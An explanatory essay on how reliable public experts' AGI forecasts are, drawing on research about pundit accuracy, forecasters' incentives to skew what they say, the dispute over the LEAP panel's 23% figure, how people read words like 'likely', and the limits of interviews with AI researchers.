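Neither of the two correlations is between fame and accuracy, but newspapers and magazines have often reported the study as if one was. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) called fame the "one consistent differentiator" between Tetlock's experts. A summary from Marquette Law School calls it "the only consistent predictor" and adds that the more famous experts did worse. Both accounts leave out thinking style, which separated good forecasters from bad ones.

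The journalists had some grounds for what they wrote. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book for the *New Yorker*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who lived "far from the limelight". Overconfidence makes probability forecasts worse. Tetlock himself writes in *The problem with punditry* that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more hits on Google. The article reports that experts who expected a boom gave an average probability of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time. Those who expected doom gave an average of 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

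There is reasonable evidence that prominent political experts tend to be overconfident, but little reason to think that fame is the best sign of a bad forecaster, or that most famous experts forecast badly. The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock's study as a whole is harsh on experts, because it asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers. Experts therefore got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million percent. Tetlock has also warned against reading too much into his results. He thinks political experts are good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, even though they forecast badly. After British politicians used his work to dismiss experts' warnings about leaving the European Union, he said in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that "completely ignoring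 them is dangerous".

### Experts who became famous for being right once

Some people become famous for predicting something that almost nobody else expected. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be evidence of poor judgment.

Suppose 100 economists predict every January whether there will be a financial crash that year, and crashes happen one year in ten. Eighty are careful. They foresee only one crash in ten, but they raise a false alarm in only one calm year out of a hundred, so each makes about one mistake per decade. The other 20 are reckless. They predict a crash in half of all years, at random, and each makes about five mistakes per decade.

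When a crash comes, 8 careful economists and 10 reckless ones will have predicted it. Reporters looking for someone who saw it coming can call any of these 18, most of whom were guessing. The 18 make an average of 3.2 mistakes per decade, compared with 1.5 for the 82 economists who missed the crash.

This happens because the crashes in the example are very hard to foresee. If the careful economists could foresee eight crashes in ten, 64 of them would have predicted this one, as would the same 10 reckless economists. Those who predicted it would average 0.9 mistakes per decade, compared with 2.1 for those who missed it. So a surprising success is a bad sign only when skill matters little and some people often make wild predictions.

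Denrell and Fang found the pattern in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation for the *Wall Street Journal*. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, while the other analysts' were off by 17.4% on average.

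Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the outcome in the final period of the data after correctly predicting high inflation. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The *Wall Street Journal* data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. A critic on the website Daily Speculations asked why Denrell and Fang had used such a short and old series, and suspected them of choosing it selectively. This is a fair objection to generalizing the size of the effect, but it doesn't undermine the logic of the example. The comparison is also fragile because it depends on one analyst with six successes.

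*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the same problem can make the best possible forecaster look bad. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. One made ideal use of the available information. The other had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration given that nearly all the outcomes lay between −2 and 2. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the exaggerator's was 2.51. But over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35.

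Judging AI forecasters by whether they foresaw the field's biggest surprises is a mistake. A researcher who predicted a breakthrough that colleagues thought impossible may have understood something they missed, or may predict breakthroughs all the time. Telling which requires a list of the researcher's other predictions, including the forgotten ones.

### When expertise improves prediction

Experience does help in some fields. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, whose judgments improve with practice. A forecaster makes a prediction under her own name and finds out the next day whether it was right. Experts do worse when feedback is weak or they have to adapt to new situations.

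*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* tested experts on a new problem and found that they had smaller errors than laypeople on all four questions, even after adjusting for age and gender. Because the study compared experts with laypeople, it suggests that knowing the subject helped, but it doesn't show that famous experts forecast better than obscure ones.

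*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* tracked experts' predictions of how many new cases the United States would have in the coming week. The median expert did worse than an unskilled baseline in the first five surveys, but better in seven of the last eight. The experts may have learned from the weekly results, but the researchers also changed how they asked for probabilities partway through, which may explain some of the improvement. Feedback can't explain all of the experts' success, because the median expert also beat the baseline in all five surveys that asked about total deaths by the end of 2020.

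AI researchers who train models can predict whether a new method will work or whether a model will pass a test, and soon find out if they were right. They can make dozens of these predictions in a year. Forecasts about AGI have had almost no such feedback, so nobody has been able to check whether researchers who are good at these everyday predictions are also good at forecasting AGI.

People inside leading AI companies also have the advantage of seeing new models early, as the 80,000 Hours review of AGI timelines noted. But this advantage comes from access rather than fame, so an unknown engineer at the same company has it and a famous professor at a university may not. It should also matter less for longer-range forecasts, since seeing a model three months before its release helps a lot with forecasts for next year and very little with forecasts for 2050.

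### How far these findings apply to AI

The workshops with biologists are the cleanest test of whether respected people give better answers, but the participants were estimating facts that somebody already knew. Predicting when AGI will arrive is harder, and forecasters get less feedback to learn from. So there is no obvious reason for status to be a better guide in AI than it was among the biologists. It still could be, because some of AI's most respected researchers invented the methods now in use, and that may give them an understanding that a long list of publications didn't give the biologists.

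Tetlock's account of how experts become prominent probably applies to AI too, because it depends on what producers and editors want from a guest, which is much the same when the subject is AI. His results about accuracy are less likely to apply. His foxes did well partly because they expected things to stay roughly as they were, which is usually a safe assumption in politics but has been a poor one in AI in recent years. The poor record of boom and doom forecasts about countries and stock markets is therefore weak evidence that a dramatic forecast about AI is wrong.

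Some famous people in AI also differ from political pundits because they run the companies they make predictions about. The head of an AI company can decide to spend billions of dollars on a larger model, so their forecasts are partly statements of plans. This makes the forecasts more informative about the company's next year, but it doesn't make the person making them a better judge of whether the plans will work.

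## What public figures gain and lose by what they say

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. She can tell an investor that AGI could be two years away, a colleague that it has an even chance of arriving by 2040, and a nervous reporter that it may not arrive in their lifetimes. All three statements are honest, but each listener hears only one, so they will come away with very different ideas of what she thinks.

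What people emphasize in public depends partly on what they stand to gain. Economists have studied this among professional forecasters of growth and interest rates, who are easier to study than AI researchers because their predictions can soon be checked.

### Ten forecasters and one prize

Imagine ten forecasters with the same information, who all think that outcome A has a 60% chance and outcome B a 40% chance. A magazine offers a prize to be split equally among those who are right. If nine say A, the tenth could also say A for a 60% chance of a tenth of the prize, worth 6% of it on average. If he says B, he has a 40% chance of the whole prize, worth 40% of it on average, so he does much better by naming the outcome he thinks less likely.

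The others can do the same arithmetic, so some of them will switch too, until six say A and four say B. Everyone then expects a tenth of a prize, since 0.6 / 6 and 0.4 / 4 both equal 0.10, and anyone who switched would expect less. The ten agree completely and none of them is certain, but the magazine's readers see a profession split six to four, with every member sounding certain.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model on this idea, in which the prize is publicity. They point out that *Business Week* used to run an article, with a photograph, about the economist whose forecast for the previous year had come closest. Reporters had little reason to draw attention to whoever had done worst. In the model, a forecaster who predicts the value *x* can expect to earn:

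expected pay = base pay − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* × *f*(*x*) / *n*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the average of the possible outcomes, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* turns out to be right, *n*(*x*) is the number of people predicting *x*, and *P* is the value of the publicity. How much the employer cares about accuracy is *s*, and how much it cares about publicity is *b*. If *b* is zero, everyone predicts *μ*. If *s* is zero, forecasters spread out until *f*(*x*) / *n*(*x*) is the same for every prediction, as the ten did. If neither is zero, the people whose employers care most about publicity make the predictions furthest from *μ*.

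The forecasters' answers can still be informative when taken together. Six of the ten say A, which matches the 60% chance they all privately give it, so a reader who sees all ten answers gets a fair idea of what the forecasters believe. An interview with any one of them would be misleading.

Forecasters in this model gain only if they are sometimes right, and the dates forecast for AGI have not yet arrived. Laster and colleagues also describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", which fits AI better. Journalists who want a range of views need someone to call for each extreme, so a forecaster can get steady publicity by always being the optimist or always the pessimist, without ever being right.

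### Caution for some audiences and boldness for others

A concern for reputation can also make people too cautious. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyze a forecaster who wants clients to think she is well informed. Her honest forecast is a weighted average of what everyone already expects, *μ*, and what her own analysis indicates, *a*:

honest forecast = (*τa* + *νμ*) / (*τ* + *ν*)

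The weights *τ* and *ν* measure how precise her analysis and the general expectation are.

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's own analysis indicates 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 3%, and if she announces it, clients who know how she works will infer that her analysis indicated 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, which would make her analysis look a point too high. She would rather have clients believe that it indicated 3%, so she has to announce 2.5%, the average of 2% and 3%.

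Leaning toward the consensus helps the forecaster only while her clients expect honesty. Once they realize what she is doing, they stop taking her forecasts at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then reveal less of what they know. The forecasts no longer lean toward the consensus, but they are less precise than honest ones. In a contest with a single prize, the forecaster has the opposite incentive. She should announce more than 3%, because few rivals will share the prize if growth turns out high.

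A laboratory experiment gives the theory some support. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people who wanted to seem well informed were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. If the same holds in AI, researchers may feel less pressure to misstate their forecasts about AGI, on which opinions vary widely, than their forecasts about next year's models.

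### What economists' forecasts show

To test their model, Laster and colleagues sorted 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth, made between 1976 and 1995, by the type of firm that employed the forecaster. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to find clients, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly help their own firms plan, differed by only 0.37 points. Mitchell and Pearce found signs of the same pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists.

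The independents strayed toward both high and low growth, with no consistent lean, and this gave them the largest errors of any group. The average forecast was more accurate than those of 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare.

Laster and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. People with unusual opinions, or too much confidence in them, may be the ones who start their own firms, in which case the independent forecasters believed their own forecasts. The type of employer also explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

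A better test would compare forecasts made under a name with forecasts made anonymously. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont used the *Business Week* survey, which printed names, and found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis on a survey that keeps its forecasters anonymous, and contradicted his results. We would expect this if established economists exaggerate only for an audience. But the surveys may differ in other ways, and economists reportedly often send an anonymous survey the same numbers they prepared for publication.

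More recently, Gemmi and Valchev (2026) found in *Biased surveys* that professional forecasters exaggerate their true beliefs in the numbers they report, but not in forecasts made without strategic incentives. An earlier version of the paper found that forecasters reacted too strongly to information only they had and too weakly to information everyone shared, as people would if they were trying to stand out.

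Together, these studies make it likely that public forecasters skew what they say, more often toward boldness than caution. They are weaker evidence of how much AI researchers do this, because economists know that someone will check their number within a year or so, whereas a researcher who predicts AGI for 2045 may have retired by then.

### The pressures on people in AI

Money is the most obvious pressure. A company that needs billions of dollars before it makes a profit will raise money more easily if investors think AGI is near, and a company trying to hire engineers away from a rival will find it easier if the engineers think so. But a later date suits some businesses better. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, called the hype around AGI an example of "hypnosis".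 Customers who expected AGI soon might hesitate to sign a long contract for business software. Microsoft had a more unusual reason to prefer a late date, because for several years its license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and it stood to lose if OpenAI announced that it had built AGI.

Researchers also care what their colleagues think, so their public forecasts can depend on who those colleagues are. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster shades her number toward what the people around her already expect, and for a researcher those are the people whose respect she wants. Imagine two researchers who both privately expect AGI in 2040. One works in a university department where most people say 2070, and tells a reporter "perhaps the 2050s". The other works at a startup where most people say 2030, and tells the same reporter "the mid-2030s", so the reporter will wrongly think they disagree.

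Political aims can also influence what people say. Someone who wants governments to regulate AI quickly has a reason to stress early dates and large dangers, because few politicians will act on a risk that is fifty years off. Someone who opposes regulation, or who wants politicians to concentrate on harms that AI is already causing, has a reason to make AGI sound remote. Neither has to invent anything, because a person who gives a 10% chance to a disaster can stress either that this is far too high or that the disaster probably won't happen.

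Public figures also have something to lose by changing their minds in public. A skeptic who has argued for twenty years that neural networks will never understand language gets invitations because of that position, and so does an inventor famous for predicting human-level AI by 2029. People who warn of extinction have the same problem, particularly if they run an organization whose donors share their fears. An interviewer who wants a reliable skeptic or pessimist may therefore hear an opinion that the person has already softened in private.

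Other people keep quiet for fear of seeming alarmist or annoying an employer. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. When a chief executive warns about risk, the same warning can both help and harm the company, because it suggests that the product is powerful, which appeals to investors, and that it could hurt someone, which worries customers and regulators.

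Optimists, skeptics and people who warn of disaster all have something to gain from their public positions and something to lose by abandoning them, so it is a mistake to discount only the people one disagrees with. Knowing that a speaker has a motive doesn't tell us which way to correct their estimate, or by how much.

### The leaders' dates and the panel's

The gap between the heads of AI companies and the LEAP panel is the clearest sign that prominent people in AI say something different from other experts. Gizmodo collected some of the company heads' statements. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI that is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

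Murphy and colleagues slightly oversimplify the leaders' predictions by giving their range as 2026–2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of AGI arriving in the next five to ten years, possibly at the lower end, which means 2030 at the earliest. The leaders were also predicting different things, and only some of them meant AI better than any human.

Even so, the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, ten years after the leaders' range ends. Both figures assume that AGI arrives this century.

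The panel's answer to another question got more attention. Its organizers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. This was the closest of the three to what some of the leaders were predicting. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists in 2030 to choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality and 28% to choose the slow one, leaving about half for the moderate one.

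### The dispute over the 23% figure

The institute first reported the 23% as a probability. Gizmodo went further, telling readers that experts gave the leaders' timeline only a 23% chance.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that panelists had predicted a share of votes and had never given a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost sure he will win the election, but nobody can tell from the 55% how sure the pollster is.

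Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a panelist gives to rapid progress. Let *h* be the share of the panel that she expects to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and *m* the share that she expects to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best answer is:

expected share = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 15% to say so if it doesn't. Her answer is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5%. Another panelist gives it a 30% chance but thinks his colleagues are hard to impress, so he expects 65% to say it happened if it does and 5% if it doesn't. His answer is 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 5 = 23%. Their answers are almost the same, even though the second panelist thinks rapid progress is three times as likely.

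One of the report's authors initially defended the use of probabilities, while agreeing that the text should say that the scenario only had to be the best match of the three. The blogger titotal took up Bouchard's criticism with the institute, which had corrected the passage by December 2, 2025. Titotal later explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Asking about votes does have an advantage, because the organizers can count the votes in 2030 and reward the panelists who came closest, whereas nobody could settle so objectively whether progress had been "rapid". A reader of titotal's post commented that researchers often ask people what others will say because it makes them more willing to be truthful. A panelist who is afraid of sounding alarmist may find it easier to predict that a quarter of her colleagues will be alarmed.

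The correction was right, but rewording can't fix the figure itself, because some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability. The 23% is therefore likely to mix answers to two different questions. It still suggests that the typical panelist did not expect most colleagues to see rapid progress by 2030, but it can't show precisely how likely the panel thought the leaders were to be right.

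Bouchard's second complaint, which the institute did not accept, was that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected almost no progress had no scenario to choose, and the high starting point could have made faster progress seem normal. The report's author replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The software part of the scenario soon looked less extravagant, because by May 2026 the testing organization METR had found a model that succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

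### Promotion or better information

A cynical explanation for the gap between the leaders and the panel is that early dates help the leaders sell products and raise money. A more charitable one is that the leaders are right to expect more than outsiders do, because they see new models months before anyone else and know what their companies plan to build. They could also be sincere without being better informed, since people who thought AGI was a century away would have been unlikely to found a company to build it.

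If leaders give earlier forecasts because they have better information, we might expect other people in the industry who share some of it to give earlier forecasts too. But Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of panelists from industry and those of other panelists. This is modest evidence against that explanation, since only about a quarter of the industry panelists worked at leading AI companies.

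If the leaders know something that others don't, outsiders should also move toward their views as the models come out. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has moved slightly in that direction. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" and level 8 a "technology of the century". Among panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes would also have happened if the leaders had been guessing and progress had been faster than the panel expected.

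Actions that cost something are better evidence of belief than words. Probability theory explains why:

odds after = odds before × P(action if sincere) / P(action if not sincere)

A leader who is raising money is about as likely to predict an early date if he doesn't believe it as if he does, so we learn almost nothing about his sincerity from the prediction. But suppose he does something expensive that 30% of sincere leaders would do and only 10% of insincere ones would. If we had thought he was as likely to be sincere as not, we should now put the odds that he is sincere at three to one, a probability of 75%.

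If a chief executive who warns of disaster delayed training a new model for several weeks to work on safety, rivals could use the time to catch up. Because the delay would put his company at a disadvantage, it would be evidence that he meant his warnings, even if it did little to make the world safer.

The company might lose less from a delay than it seemed, since it could carry on with other research and might gain a useful reputation for caution. A delay would also be better evidence that he fears powerful AI than of when he expects it. Spending on data centers is better evidence that he expects it soon, though a chief executive reveals less by spending investors' money than by spending their own.

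People who leave a company can also be informative, because they no longer have to protect it. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. But he had also recently changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people, so his new statements were not just opinions he had been holding back.

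Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. (OpenAI later said it would not take them.) He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and continued to predict that AGI could arrive within a few years. A wish to raise OpenAI's value can't explain those predictions, so at least some of the early AGI dates given by people at AI companies are sincere.

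People who are alarmed or disillusioned have more reason to quit, so former employees are not a fair sample of their colleagues. Some go on to start a rival company or a campaign, which gives them new reasons to exaggerate. The most useful witness would be someone who retired for reasons unrelated to AI, sold their shares, and still forecast the same date as they did before leaving.

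## What an open-ended interview does to an answer

An interview can misrepresent even a researcher with nothing to gain or lose, because an answer depends on how the interviewer asks the question. In an open-ended, or unstructured, interview, the interviewer thinks of questions along the way, reacts to what the guest says, and often decides afterwards which parts to keep.

### How two people who agree can appear to disagree

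Suppose two researchers have the same beliefs. Both think there is a 70% chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs within ten years, and a 20% chance that it will be able to do every job, including nursing and plumbing.

A podcast host tells the first researcher how much the latest models have impressed him, and asks whether AGI is five or ten years away. She takes AGI to mean AI that can do most office work, and says it will likely arrive within ten years. A newspaper reporter reminds the second researcher that people have been promising thinking machines since the 1950s, and asks whether AGI is more of the same hype. He takes AGI to mean a machine that can do any job, and says it's unlikely within ten years, although AI could threaten office jobs much sooner. The reporter has room for one sentence, and prints only that he thinks AGI is unlikely within ten years.

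The public has now heard one expert call AGI likely within a decade and another call it unlikely. Both told the truth, and they would have given identical probabilities if asked the same question with the same definition of AGI. But neither interviewer defined the term, and each hinted at the answer he expected. Asking whether AGI is "five or ten years" away, for example, makes an expert less likely to answer "fifty".

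In March 2026, headlines announced that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, thought AGI had arrived. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows the question he was answering. Fridman defined AGI, in what he called a "ridiculous definition perhaps", as an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked whether this was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

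He then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said forever. An AI might create an app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and the company could go out of business soon after. A little later he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, notes that few AI researchers agree with Fridman's definition of AGI, though they also disagree with one another. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind defines it as an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. An AI that built one short-lived app would meet Fridman's definition but none of these.

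Huang said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test.

Published interviews often leave out what a reader would need to notice such problems. Potter and Hepburn, in *Qualitative interviews in psychology*, complain that psychologists tend to leave the interviewer out of their reports and say little about how they set up the interview. Newspapers, too, rarely print the question that prompted a quotation.

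### What people mean by "likely"

Even with a shared definition, we would not know how confident the two invented researchers were, because they answered in words. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to interpret a word such as "likely" consistently, but that interpretations vary between people. It might mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. Official scales differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% at NATO.

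Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well readers recover the intended meaning. They showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers might have meant. They then compared each reader's range with the official one:

match = width of the overlap / width of the two ranges combined

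"Very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If a reader takes it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the match is 10/19, or 53%. With words alone, the average match was 32%. Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised it to 66%, but putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up box made little difference.

Readers did worst with "unlikely", a natural word to use about an AI catastrophe. On the IPCC's scale, it covers any probability below 33%. Two researchers who put the chance of human extinction at 1% and 25% can both call it unlikely, though they would probably want very different laws.

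Even people with technical training seem to disagree about what probability phrases mean. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 people to put numbers on 29 phrases, and found large disagreements among statisticians as well as other respondents. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, found that even professional avalanche forecasters varied widely in the probabilities they attached to the scale they use at work. Members of the public who use the forecasts also gave different numbers for words such as "likely" depending on whether the question asked for a percentage or a frequency. Asking for a number is therefore much better than asking for a word, but the number still depends somewhat on how the question is asked.

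### What job interviews show

Psychologists have studied interviews most thoroughly in hiring, where employers can later check how well people do the job. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the average correlation with later job performance is 0.42 for structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. If interview ratings and performance follow bell curves, an employer choosing between two random applicants would pick the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one, compared with 50% by chance.

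The correlations vary a lot around these averages. In roughly one setting in ten, the correlation for a structured interview would be below 0.18, which is about the average for unstructured interviews.

A conversation can make a judgment worse. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) had 76 Carnegie Mellon students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one semester. The interviewers also knew the student's previous grades. Their predictions correlated at 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 for students they had not interviewed. The previous grades alone would have given a correlation of 0.65.

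In some of the interviews, the student being interviewed secretly switched to random answers halfway through. The interviewer could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the student looked at the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the student said yes, and otherwise no. "Do you enjoy morning classes?" got a yes and "Do you ever skip classes?" got a no. None of these interviews broke down, and interviewers who got random answers thought they had learned about as much as those who got honest ones.

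Dana and colleagues think this happens because people can turn almost any set of answers into a coherent story. An interviewer who hears something surprising can revise the story or ask follow-up questions until the answers fit. In a second experiment, students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and the interviews neither helped nor harmed their predictions. But these students also found random answers as informative as honest ones, so there is stronger evidence that interviews create false confidence than that they make predictions worse.

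All of this evidence comes from job interviews, which employers use to predict how the interviewee will perform. A podcast host asks the interviewee to predict what AI will do, so the correlations don't show how accurate AI researchers' forecasts are. But podcast listeners probably develop the same false confidence. Someone who has listened to a researcher for two hours will tend to feel that they know what the researcher believes, even if the host never asked for a date or a definition.

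### Who took part in interviews about AI

Several projects have interviewed AI researchers more systematically than journalists do. In one of the earliest, Alexander Kruel emailed questions to 37 experts in 2011 and 2012. He asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), only 20 gave all three dates, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Of the 27 people whose predictions were detailed enough for the MIRI dataset, 10 were AGI researchers. Because AGI researchers tend to expect human-level AI sooner, Kruel's medians are probably earlier than the field's would have been.

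Vael Gates came much closer to interviewing ordinary researchers. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 people, 92 of whom came from a random selection of submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. The interviewees' median age was 30, and they included 38 PhD students and only three full professors. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, and having to agree to such a long conversation may still have put off people with little interest in the subject.

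Two other projects deliberately spoke to people who already worried about AI. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project for the research organization FAR AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them partly for diversity and partly because they were easy to reach. McLean acknowledges that all of them at least partly accepted that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute was available to reply.

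AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* has similar problems, because the interviewers contacted researchers they knew or knew of, and everyone who took part spends working time on reducing AI risk. AI Impacts acknowledges that such people have an incentive to see the evidence as strong, and tells readers to treat the interviews as the case for worrying about AI rather than a neutral review. This good advice would apply equally to many podcasts.

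### Turning conversations into percentages

Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction from "badly done" AI, meaning self-modifying AGI that nobody has proved safe. The answers can't be averaged, because some of them don't give a probability of extinction. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Peter Gacs said nearly 1%. Pei Wang saw little sense in talking about probability here. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, but thought their survival would depend on their "robot masters".

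The numbers are also easy to misuse. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% if people build AGI badly, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they will. That person's overall estimate of extinction from this cause is 2%, but copying the 10% into a list of p(doom) figures would make it look five times as high.

Gates's results depend heavily on how people code the answers. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* acknowledges that the interviews defined AGI imprecisely. In one example of the wording, Gates described AI that could perhaps replace all human jobs, recalled the progress since 2012, and said that continued investment and better hardware might take it further. Gates then asked whether such AI would ever exist. Gates also said that progress might hit a limit, but most of the introduction to the question gave reasons to say yes.

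Of the 97 interviewees, 75% said at some point that AGI would happen, and 22% said only that it never would. Nine people gave a rough time frame at one point and ruled AGI out at another.

Gates also asked about the alignment problem, presenting the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 accepted the argument at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. When comparing subfields, the team counted anyone who had ever accepted it as accepting it, which gives an acceptance rate of 58%. Counting anyone who had ever rejected it as rejecting it would have given at most 39%.

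The team acknowledges other weaknesses. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of the coding, and Gates did not check all of it. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested, so people who doubted AGI or rejected the arguments were less likely to be asked whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 were potentially interested, but the share among all 97 would probably have been lower.

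The interviews also changed some of the opinions they were supposed to measure. When the team followed up five or six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. The project seems to have been partly outreach, since *AI Risk Discussions website* says the team wanted a site that people could forward to AI researchers.

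A more recent project shows why it is risky to treat interviewees as a sample of the field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviews were about automating AI research, so we can't conclude that 80% of leading researchers would have named it unprompted.

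Field and colleagues also found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Industry and other experts on the LEAP panel differed only slightly, but most of the industry panelists worked outside those companies, so the two findings don't conflict.

### What interviews do better than questionnaires

Interviews are much better than questionnaires at finding out why people believe what they do. Gates's interviewees who thought AGI would never happen most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Those who rejected the alignment argument might all have ticked the same box on a questionnaire, but they had very different reasons. Some expected companies to test systems and fix the problems before releasing them, while others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too.

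A conversation can also expose a misunderstanding. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Interviewees often called this a bad definition and answered using one they preferred. People filling in a questionnaire might do the same without anyone knowing.

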